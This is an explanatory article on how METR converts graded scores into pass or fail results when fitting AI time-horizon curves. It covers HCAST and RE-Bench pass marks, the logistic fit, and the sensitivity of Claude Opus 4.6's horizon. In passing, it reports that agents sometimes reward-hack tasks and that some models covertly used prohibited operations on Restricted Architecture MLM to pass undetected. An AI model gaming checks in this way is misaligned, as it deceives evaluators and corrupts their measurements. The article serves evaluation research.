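# Converting Partial-Credit Scores to Pass or Fail in AI Time Horizon Estimates

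## How a time horizon is estimated from task scores

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability as a length of human working time. If a system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, a curve fitted to its test results gives it an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of the time, at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), appeared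 on November 20. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The curve behind these figures describes a chance of success, so its data are successes and failures. Many tasks have results that fall in between. For example, one of METR's eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30, and an agent that speeds it up by a factor of 12 has only partly succeeded. When a task has a graded score like this, METR sets a pass mark and replaces the score with 1 if it reaches the mark and 0 if it does not. This conversion, called binarization, counts a run that just misses the mark the same as a run that achieves nothing.

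### Runs, scores and human times

An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. In a run, the agent works on one task until it finishes or hits a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. A scoring program then grades the result as pass or fail, or on a continuous scale. METR's staff also look for runs in which the agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the task, called reward hacks, and rescore them if needed.

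The suite that METR used through the first half of 2026 has 228 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from about a minute to many hours. The last five are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research from RE-Bench. All the atomic actions are pass-or-fail by nature, and so are many of the other tasks. The partial-credit tasks are all in HCAST and RE-Bench, among the longer tasks, which matter most for estimating the time horizons of strong agents.

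Each task needs a human completion time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to make timed attempts at the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For two successful attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. On HCAST, a person succeeds by reaching the same score that METR requires of the agent, so the pass mark can affect the human time as well as the agent's results.

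These times are rough. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 29% of the tasks as lacking a valid measured time, and METR uses an expert's estimate for those. By METR's own analysis, 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four.

An agent's behavior varies between runs, so METR runs each agent on each task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new measurements, gives the number as six. The agent's pass rate on a task is the share of these runs that reach the pass mark, so six passes in eight runs give a pass rate of 0.75.

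Pass rates vary a great deal between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is thus an average over tasks, and the agent's pass rate on many of them is far from 50%.

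### The success curve

METR models an agent's chance of success on a task as

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that one run passes and $t$ is the task's human time. For each agent, the fit estimates $h$, a length of time in the same unit as $t$, and the slope $\beta$, which determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. The logarithms are natural.

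The formula is easier to read as a statement about odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

When $t$ equals $h$ the odds are 1 and the agent has an even chance, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. For an 80% chance the odds must be 0.8/0.2 = 4. Setting $(h/t)^{\beta} = 4$ and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

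$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If an agent has $h$ = 120 minutes and $\beta$ = 1, its 80% horizon is 120 × 1/4 = 30 minutes, and its odds of success on an eight-hour task are 120/480, which is a 20% chance. If the slope $\beta$ were 0.5 instead, the 50% horizon $h$ would still be 120 minutes, but the 80% horizon would drop to 120 × 1/16 = 7.5 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which by this formula corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1.

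### Fitting the curve

To find $h$ and $\beta$ for an agent, METR looks for the pair of values that makes the observed results most probable. METR gives the quantity to maximize, up to a constant factor, as

$$\ell = \sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\bigl[\,S\log p + (1-S)\log(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

In this weighted log-likelihood, $S$ is the agent's observed pass rate on a task, $p$ is the chance of passing that the curve predicts, and $w$ is the task's weight. The weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, or group of similar tasks. In a family of 16, each task has weight 1/4, so the whole family counts four times as much as a task with no similar tasks, rather than 16 times as much. The number of runs doesn't affect the weight, so a task with eight runs counts the same as one with six.

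The expression in brackets comes from the arithmetic of coin tosses. If an agent passes $k$ of $n$ runs, and each run is an independent toss with chance $p$, the logarithm of the probability of that result is $k\log p + (n-k)\log(1-p)$ plus a term that does not depend on $p$. Divide by $n$, write $S$ for $k/n$, and the bracket appears. Taken alone, it is largest when $p = S$. No single curve can match the pass rate on every task, so the fit settles for a compromise, and calculus shows which one. At the best-fitting values,

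$$\sum w\,(S-p) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum w\,(S-p)\log t = 0$$

The first condition requires the predicted successes to add up to the observed ones. The second requires the same after each success is multiplied by the logarithm of the task's human time. With the tasks, their times and their weights held fixed, an agent's scores therefore affect the estimate only through two totals, $\sum wS$ and $\sum wS\log t$. A change of pass mark that doesn't alter either total doesn't alter the horizon.

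The formula would also work if $S$ were the agent's mean graded score instead of an average of ones and zeros, provided the score runs from 0 to 1. But the bracket would no longer be the log-probability of a series of passes and failures, and the curve would describe an expected score. Its 50% point would be the human time at which the agent earns half of full credit on average, which it can do without passing any of its runs.

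Failures on very short tasks can lengthen an agent's estimated 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so a failure lowers the log-likelihood far more than a pass does. Where the predicted chance of success is 99.9%, a pass contributes about −0.001 and a failure about −6.9. A few such failures push the fit toward a shallower slope, which can move the 50% point to longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. A stricter pass mark on short tasks could therefore lengthen a strong agent's 50% horizon by turning some passes into failures.

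Until March 3, 2026, METR's calculation also penalized steep slopes, which METR now regards as a mistake. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so figures published before that date are not quite comparable with later ones.

That correction is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within them, then runs, and refits the curve each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The suite has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours on it unreliable. The bootstrap keeps the pass marks fixed, so the interval does not include uncertainty about where they should be set.

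### Item response theory

METR's model closely resembles those of item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results. Each test-taker has an ability $\theta$ and each question, or item, has a difficulty $b$, and the statistician estimates both together from a table of right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter logistic model, the chance of a right answer is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $a$, the item's discrimination, measures how sharply the item separates test-takers just below its difficulty from those just above it. Replacing $\theta$ with $\log h$, $b$ with $\log t$ and $a$ with $\beta$ gives METR's formula, except that the slope belongs to the agent (the test-taker) instead of the item. The larger difference is that Kwa and colleagues take difficulty from the human time instead of estimating it from the agents' results. This puts $h$ in minutes or hours, whereas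 abilities estimated from test results alone are on an arbitrary scale, which one can shift or stretch without changing any prediction. However, human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian let each task's difficulty depart from its human time, they found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though it grew fairly steadily elsewhere. Their models, like METR's, treat every run as a 0 or a 1, but other item response models allow several grades per item.

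### One task, five graded runs

An invented example shows how binarization changes the data before a curve is fitted. Suppose a task asks for a faster version of a program and takes a skilled person two hours. Scores range continuously from 0 for no improvement to 1 for the full speed-up. An agent makes five runs, and the table converts each score to pass or fail using a lenient pass mark of 0.5 and a strict one of 0.9.

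| Run | Graded score | Result at pass mark 0.5 | Result at pass mark 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The same five runs yield a pass rate of 0.80 under the lenient pass mark, a pass rate of 0.20 under the strict one, and a mean score of 0.68. The mean score falls between the two pass rates here, but not always. Five runs that all scored 0.45 would have a pass rate of zero under either mark and a mean score of 0.45.

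The pass rate and the mean also respond to different changes in performance. If the first run had scored 0 instead of 0.35, neither pass rate would change, but the mean would drop to 0.61. If the fourth run had scored 0.91 instead of 0.85, the pass rate at the strict mark would double to 0.40, while the mean would rise only from 0.68 to 0.69.

Suppose that this task were the only evidence and that the slope were known to be 1. The best fit then has $p = S$, and the odds formula gives $h = t \times S/(1-S)$. With a human time of two hours, the 50% horizon is eight hours under the lenient pass mark and 30 minutes under the strict one. The mean score gives four and a quarter hours, which is the task length at which the agent earns half credit. A real fit also uses many other tasks, most of which may have no graded score, and these reduce the effect of any one pass mark. The reduction is smallest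 for the strongest agents, because their horizons lie near the long end of the suite, where only a handful of tasks constrain the curve.

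## METR's pass marks for HCAST, RE-Bench and its 2026 tasks

METR's graded tasks come from HCAST and RE-Bench, which both tie the pass mark to human performance but define success differently. For an HCAST task, METR fixes a score and measures how long people take to reach it, while for a RE-Bench task it fixes a working time of eight hours and measures what score people reach.

### Atomic actions and HCAST targets

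The software atomic actions need no pass mark. Each is a multiple-choice question or a blank to fill in, such as a missing word of code or the answer to a sum, so a response is either right or wrong. METR wrote 71 of them and dropped the five that more than one human tester failed. A model can still pass by luck, since a random guess has a 25% chance of being right on some questions, but Kwa and colleagues found that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

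On HCAST, a program scores every attempt between 0 and 1. Many tasks can only return 0 or 1. For the rest, METR's staff choose a target score by hand. The human testers try to reach this target, and an agent's run passes if it reaches the same target. METR also had someone complete every task at least once, so every target is within human reach.

Testers work in the same environment as the agents and earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other testers. METR throws out attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Kwa and colleagues were left with 286 successes from about 460 attempts, and only the successes count toward the human times. Many failures had little to do with how long the task takes. Some testers lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme gave testers a reason to guess quickly or give up early for a task where they expected to earn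 more.

Each task's human time is based on few observations. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a task typically has about four human attempts before failed ones are excluded.

### Raw scores on RE-Bench

RE-Bench tasks have no natural point of completion. Each asks for the best result possible, and a better one is nearly always conceivable. The seven original tasks use these raw measures, as Kwa and colleagues list them:

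| Task | Raw measure | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Logarithm of the time a script takes to fine-tune a model on 1,000 data points | Lower |
| Optimize a Kernel | Logarithm of the time a graphics processor takes for a running-sum calculation on 10¹¹ inputs | Lower |
| Fix Embedding | log(loss − 1.5) of a repaired language model on a test set of web text | Lower |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | log(loss − 1.5) of a language model built from a limited set of operations | Lower |
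| Scaling Law Experiment | Loss achieved by the chosen training settings, plus the error in predicting that loss | Lower |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Average win rate against two other versions of GPT-2, with another language model as judge | Higher |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Share of 175 programming-contest problems solved | Higher |

Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. Subtracting 1.5 before taking the logarithm makes later improvements count for more. A drop in loss from 2.5 to 2.0 halves the excess over 1.5, and so does the smaller drop from 2.0 to 1.75.

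These measures have different units and directions. Wijk, Lin and colleagues, who introduced the tasks in their 2024 paper *RE-Bench*, put them on a common scale. The solution that a participant starts from gets a score of 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. If their raw scores are $y_0$ and $y_1$, a result with raw score $y$ has the normalized score

$$z = \frac{y-y_0}{y_1-y_0}$$

When lower is better, the denominator is negative and any improvement makes the numerator negative too, so a better result still gets a higher $z$. In an invented runtime task, the starting program takes 1,000 seconds and the reference solution takes 100. A program that takes 500 seconds scores log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30, and one that takes 50 seconds scores log 20 / log 10, or about 1.30. Each halving of the runtime adds about 0.30, and the score is not capped at 1.

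Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. Of these, 24% scored 1 or more, meaning they matched or beat the reference solution, and 18% scored 0. METR's formula for fitting the success curve only works with values between 0 and 1, so a score of 1.3 can't be used unchanged. Binarization solves this by turning 1.3 into 1, although METR has also refitted its curves without pass marks.

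### The RE-Bench pass mark

For each RE-Bench task, METR averages the scores of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours, and counts an agent's run as a success if it reaches that average. It does not use the reference solution as the pass mark. METR assigns every RE-Bench task a human time of eight hours.

Normalization doesn't change which runs pass under this rule. It only shifts and stretches the scale, so a run that beats the average raw score also beats the average normalized score. However, using the logarithm of the time as the raw score does change the pass mark. Suppose that two people's programs take 100 and 400 seconds. Averaging the logarithms gives a pass mark of 200 seconds, the geometric mean, while the ordinary average is 250. An agent whose program takes 220 seconds fails under the logarithmic average but would pass under the ordinary one.

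The mark is also an estimate based on about ten human attempts per task (71 attempts across seven tasks), so one unusually good or bad run can move it noticeably. If nine people average 0.6 and a tenth person scores 1.6, the mark rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

Models can also reach the pass mark by breaking a task's rules. On Restricted Architecture MLM, they sometimes use prohibited operations indirectly, in ways the automatic check can't detect. Kwa and colleagues concluded that this cheating did not meaningfully affect their results.

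### What a pass means under each rule

| | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to human testers | Reach the target score | Get the best score possible in eight hours |
| Pass mark | The target score | Average score of human runs lasting 7 to 9 hours |
| Human time | Geometric mean of the successful attempts' times | Eight hours for every task |
| Human attempts below the mark | Left out of the human time | Included in the average that sets the mark |
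| AI tools for human testers | Forbidden | Allowed |

An agent passes an HCAST task if it does what METR asked the human testers to do, and METR bases the human time only on testers who also succeeded. On RE-Bench, the agent has to match the average human result. Many of the human runs fall below that average, about half of them if the scores are symmetric around their mean.

As a result, an agent that performed exactly like RE-Bench's human testers would also pass about half of its runs, and a 50% pass rate on eight-hour tasks implies a horizon of eight hours. A person who works for eight hours thus has a horizon of about eight hours, which Kwa and colleagues call one natural interpretation of the measure. HCAST's rule does not guarantee this, because testers can fail a task much more or much less than half the time. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a success curve to their human testers'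 results, they got a horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid the testers for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because many of the failures resulted from the payment scheme.

Kwa and colleagues note that RE-Bench's human scores may be biased upward because testers could use AI tools. The pass mark is the average human score, so a higher average makes it harder for the agent to pass. A person without AI tools would also probably need more than eight hours to reach that mark, so the tasks' eight-hour rating is arguably too short. Both effects lower the agent's estimated horizon.

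Neither rule depends on the agent's working time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that matches eight hours of human work passes whether it takes one hour or ten.

### One task under both rules

The two rules can give different human times to the same task, even with the same pass mark. Suppose three people work on an optimization task for eight hours, and each person's score rises at a steady rate.

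| Tester | Score after 8 hours | Time to reach 0.4 | Time to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 8 h | Not reached |
| B | 0.8 | 4 h | 8 h |
| C | 1.2 | 2 h 40 min | 5 h 20 min |

Under RE-Bench's rule, the pass mark is the average score, 0.8, and the human time is eight hours. If METR had instead treated this as an HCAST task with a target of 0.8, only B and C would have succeeded, and the human time would be the geometric mean of their times, about 6.5 hours. For a given pass rate and slope, the horizon that a single task implies is proportional to its human time, so the RE-Bench rule would give an agent a horizon about 22% longer from the same runs.

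The gap comes from leaving out tester A, who at the same steady rate would have needed 16 hours to reach 0.8. With A included, the geometric mean would be 8.8 hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, which understates what agents can do. They expect this bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half the testers succeed.

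An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as one would expect if the correction lengthens the horizons of older and newer models by similar factors. How far to trust the higher horizons depends on why people failed, because running out of time is evidence that a task is long, while leaving for a better-paid task is not.

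### Why the pass mark and the human time belong together

People reach a lower pass mark sooner. If METR lowered a task's pass mark but kept the human time for the old mark, an agent would get credit for a long task after doing only the part that people finish early.

The three testers show how large the error can be. After four hours their scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.4. RE-Bench's rule could therefore make this an eight-hour task with a pass mark of 0.8, or a four-hour task with a pass mark of 0.4. Suppose that an agent passes 20% of its runs at the higher mark and a third of them at the lower one. With a slope of 1, the horizon implied by a single task is the human time multiplied by the odds of success:

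| Pass mark | Human time | Pass rate | Odds | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 h | 1/5 | 1/4 | 2 h |
| 0.4 | 4 h | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2 h |
| 0.4 | 8 h (not updated) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4 h |

The first two rows give the same horizon. In the last row the horizon doubles, although the agent did the same work and people's speed is unchanged. People need only four hours for what the agent did, so the doubled figure no longer measures what a time horizon is supposed to measure.

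Whether people or agents score higher on RE-Bench depends on the time budget. Wijk and colleagues found that with two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as people. With eight hours, people scored slightly higher than the best agents. With 32 hours, which participants spread over several attempts, people scored twice as high as the best agent. Human scores rose faster with time than agents' scores, so a pass mark set at the human average for two hours would be far easier for an agent to reach than one set at the average for eight.

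Either pass mark could be reasonable if the task is rated at the matching human time. If METR had used the two-hour average as its pass mark but still rated the tasks at eight hours, it would have counted two hours of human progress as success on an eight-hour task. For any given pass rate and slope, the horizon implied by a RE-Bench task would then be four times too long.

Wijk and colleagues compared average scores, so their comparison can't be used to work out an agent's pass rate at each mark. An agent can have a high average because of a few excellent runs while most of its runs miss the mark. The 32-hour result also combines separate attempts, so it doesn't show what one person would achieve by working on a task for 32 hours without starting over.

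Updating the human time is harder under HCAST's rule, because a different target changes who succeeds. If the target for the three testers drops from 0.8 to 0.4, B and C need half as long as before. But A now succeeds too, after eight hours, so the geometric mean falls by only a third, from 6.5 hours to 4.4. A stricter target removes the slower testers from the calculation, so the measured human time rises by less than the extra work would suggest. METR can't always recalculate the times from old records. Testers who reached the target had no reason to continue, so METR often doesn't know how long a higher score would have taken.

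The time people need to reach a given level of performance also depends on their tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, the same kind of problem as RE-Bench's Optimize LLM Foundry. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours.

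RE-Bench's pass marks are based on people who used the AI tools of 2024. If METR repeated the human runs with current tools, the eight-hour average would probably be higher, so agents would need a higher score to pass tasks still rated at eight hours. A time horizon based on such scores would compare an agent with a person using AI, while HCAST uses an unaided person as its standard.

### Time Horizon 1.1

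METR kept its method when it released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, but changed many of the tasks. According to METR, the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228 after it added 73, all from HCAST, and removed 15. The number of RE-Bench tasks in the suite fell from seven to five. METR generally modified or removed tasks whose descriptions were confusing, whose scoring programs had errors, or on which an agent could easily get a high score without doing the intended work.

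Errors like these can matter more than the exact position of a pass mark, because moving the mark doesn't correct them. If a scoring program gives a broken solution a full score, the run passes under any mark, and if it rejects a correct solution, the run fails under any reasonable mark.

METR also revised 53 of the tasks it kept. It changed only the definition of 27, only the estimated human time of 13, and both for the other 13. Keeping the old human time for the first 27 is harmless where the revision only clarified the instructions or closed a loophole that human testers hadn't used. It would be a problem where the revision also made success easier or harder for people, for the reason the three testers illustrate. METR doesn't separately count the revisions that affected scoring.

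The new suite has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. The times for the other 26 are estimates of how long a person would take to succeed. Kwa and colleagues based such estimates on evidence like the length of informal test runs and the times of similar tasks. If the estimator's standard for success is looser or stricter than the scoring program's, the human time corresponds to a different pass mark from the agent's, and no record of human attempts would reveal the mismatch.

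Some models' horizons changed considerably on the new suite. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, but that seems to have had little effect, since o3's horizon on the new tasks was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. Comparing horizons on the old and new suites doesn't separate the effect of corrected scoring from that of adding new tasks, so it can't show how much of GPT-5's gain came from each.

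The five remaining RE-Bench tasks soon became easy for the strongest agents. METR (2026) reported that by March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of its runs on them. Once an agent reaches the human average on every run, scoring higher on these tasks does not raise its pass rate.

### TH2 and MCI

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers a new version of the time horizon, TH2, and a statistical model called MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks, some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and others that are more open-ended. In one task that relies heavily on judgment, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers grade the design. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and they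 did worse than people.

Human graders also need a standard of success, and the reported results suggest that the choice of standard can matter a lot. Newsroom America reports that at evaluation design, models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". Yet METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Usefulness therefore seems to be a stricter standard than the bar, and a design could meet the bar without being useful.

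Switching from automatic to human grading can by itself lower an agent's measured success. In earlier work, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders assess it holistically instead of relying on an algorithm. A person may object to work that is hard to use or misses the purpose of the task, even if it passes every check that the author of the grading program thought to specify. Adding human-graded tasks to a suite therefore changes what counts as a success, even if the agents and the human times stay the same.

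The HCAST and RE-Bench rules don't carry over directly to such work. A tester can aim for an HCAST target because a program defines it in advance, and METR can average RE-Bench results because they are numbers. A verdict like "borderline above the bar" is a grade on an ordered scale. To use it in an ordinary success curve, someone must first decide whether it counts as a pass, and for Opus 5.5 on evaluation design that decision could change a typical result from 0 to 1. An item response model for ordered grades could use the verdict as it is. The HCAST and RE-Bench rules apply to results through Time Horizon 1.1, and the TH2 and MCI figures may treat graded and judged results differently.

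## Claude Opus 4.6 on RE-Bench: how far a horizon depends on the pass mark

In March 2026, METR checked how much its time horizons depend on the 34 tasks it has made public: one atomic action, 28 HCAST tasks and all five remaining RE-Bench tasks. It refitted the success curves using only the private tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon rose or fell by no more than 5% to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

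METR traced this drop almost entirely to RE-Bench. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, already passed all its runs on one of the five tasks. On the other four, the pass rates rose sharply between the two models:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | 0% | 100% |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling Law Experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Fix Embedding | 50% | 100% |

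Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized RE-Bench. The model also does well on other optimization problems. METR suspects the result just shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

This comparison removes tasks rather than varying the pass mark, but it can still be used to work out how a stricter mark would affect the horizon. Adding a task to the data leaves the best-fitting curve unchanged if the agent's pass rate on that task equals the curve's prediction. A curve with a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes predicts a pass rate of about 48% on eight-hour tasks. So if a stricter pass mark had cut Opus 4.6's pass rates on RE-Bench from nearly 100% to about 48%, adding RE-Bench to the private tasks would have left the horizon at 7 hours 11 minutes. If the mark had been so strict that every run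 failed, the horizon would have been shorter than that. METR's comparison doesn't give the graded scores needed to calculate how much stricter the mark would have to be in either case.

### From graded scores to pass rates

Suppose that an agent's scores on a task follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. With a pass mark of $c$, its expected pass rate is

$$S = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - c}{s}\right)$$

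where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The table shows what happens when the pass mark drops by 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.15, an invented value.

| Mean score relative to the original mark | Pass rate at the original mark | Pass rate at a mark 0.1 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1 below | 25% | 50% |
| Equal | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1 above | 75% | 91% |
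| 0.3 above | 98% | 99.6% |

The pass mark matters most for an agent whose typical score is close to it. On three of the RE-Bench tasks in METR's comparison, Opus 4.5 had pass rates of 25% or 50%, so by this model a small change in the mark, up or down, would have affected its results considerably. Opus 4.6 passed nearly every run, so a more lenient mark could hardly have helped it. A stricter mark might have hurt it a little or a lot, depending on how far its scores were above the original one.

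The same formula shows how much an agent has to improve to produce jumps like those from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% passes eight runs out of eight about two times in three, so an observed pass rate of 100% doesn't require a perfect agent. To go from 50% to 95%, the mean score has to rise by 0.25 if the standard deviation is 0.15, but only by 0.08 if it is 0.05. Going from 5% to 95%, which can look like a jump from 0% to 100% when there are only a few runs, takes a rise of 0.49 with the larger standard deviation or 0.16 with the smaller. On RE-Bench's scale, 0.16 is about a sixth of the way from the starting solution to the reference solution, so a modest improvement can take an agent with consistent scores from failing every run to passing every run.

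METR's data suggest that agents are often consistent across runs of the same task. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would be only about 60% if the runs were independent and had the pass rates that the fitted curves predict. Many of the tasks are pass-or-fail, so this result doesn't directly describe graded scores. But if graded tasks behave similarly, a slightly different pass mark would completely change the result on a few of them and have no effect on most.

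### From pass rates to horizons

The effect of one task's pass rate on the horizon is easiest to calculate if the slope $\beta$ stays fixed, because the fit then only has to make the predicted successes add up to the observed ones, $\sum_i w_i S_i = \sum_i w_i p_i$.

If a new pass mark changes the pass rate on task $j$ by $\Delta S_j$, the left side changes by $w_j\,\Delta S_j$, and $h$ has to change until the right side matches. A small change in $\log h$ changes each prediction $p_i$ by $\beta\,p_i(1-p_i)$ times that amount. Therefore

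$$\Delta \log h \approx \frac{w_j\,\Delta S_j}{\beta \sum_i w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The product $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for a task at the agent's horizon and nearly zero for a task that the agent almost always passes or fails. Only tasks fairly close to the horizon therefore add much to the sum in the denominator, and each one matters more when there are fewer of them. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay about METR's original suite, counts only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that contained leading models' horizons in 2025. One reply to the essay notes that Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly double GPT-5's, although their overall scores were about 75% and 70%.

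In an invented numerical example, a suite has 15 equally weighted tasks. Five take a person 30 minutes, five take two hours, and five take eight hours. The example uses the average slope from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which is roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, or about 0.87 with natural logarithms. If the agent has an eight-hour horizon and its pass rates match the curve exactly, at 92%, 77% and 50%, the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 2.51.

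Now suppose the five eight-hour tasks are graded, and the agent's scores on each have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a mean equal to the pass mark. Lowering the mark by 0.1 on one task raises its pass rate from 50% to 75%. This changes $\log h$ by 0.25/(0.87 × 2.51), or about 0.11, and raises the horizon from eight hours to nine. If the mark drops by 0.1 on all five, the formula gives 14.2 hours, but it is accurate only for small changes, and solving the condition exactly gives 15.0 hours. Raising all five marks by 0.1 lowers the horizon to 4.7 hours.

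Changing the pass mark therefore changes the horizon by nearly a factor of two in each direction. This is about the size of the error bars on METR's estimates, which METR said in January 2026 had historically been about a factor of two each way.

### When the slope is free

METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each agent. Raising the pass rates on the longest tasks then flattens the curve as well as lifting it, which moves the 50% point to even longer tasks. The next table repeats the example with a slope fitted to the agent, and adds a second suite with five more tasks. The extra tasks each take people 32 hours, and the agent passes them 23% of the time, as the original curve predicts.

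| Longest tasks in the suite | Slope | Horizon with marks 0.1 higher | Horizon with original marks | Horizon with marks 0.1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Fixed | 4.7 h | 8 h | 15.0 h |
| 8 hours | Free | 4.0 h | 8 h | 83 h |
| 32 hours | Fixed | 5.3 h | 8 h | 12.3 h |
| 32 hours | Free | 5.2 h | 8 h | 12.7 h |

The 83-hour estimate is an extrapolation. With the lower pass marks, the agent passes 77% of its runs on two-hour tasks and 75% on eight-hour tasks, so the fitted curve is nearly flat over that range. Without the 32-hour tasks, the suite has nothing above eight hours to make the curve fall. With them, letting the slope vary barely changes the 50% horizon. METR's suite has some tasks longer than eight hours but none longer than 30, so for an agent like Opus 4.6 it lies somewhere between these two cases.

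METR also tried giving all agents the same slope. Its figures imply that Opus 4.6's horizon is then about 8 hours 20 minutes on the full suite and about 5 hours 45 minutes without the public tasks. The drop is 31%, compared with 40% when each agent has its own slope. The shared slope also predicted results on held-out task families better than any other curve METR compared, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed its advantage over METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Sharing the slope would therefore make horizons less sensitive to a few pass marks without making predictions worse, though the fixed-slope rows of the table show that some sensitivity would remain.

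### Trends and gaps

Education researchers had the same problem with school tests. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law of 2002, required states to report the percentage of students who scored at or above a cut score called "proficient". *The problem with “proficiency”* (Ho, 2008) showed that trends in these percentages and gaps between groups of students depend on where the cut falls in the distribution of scores.

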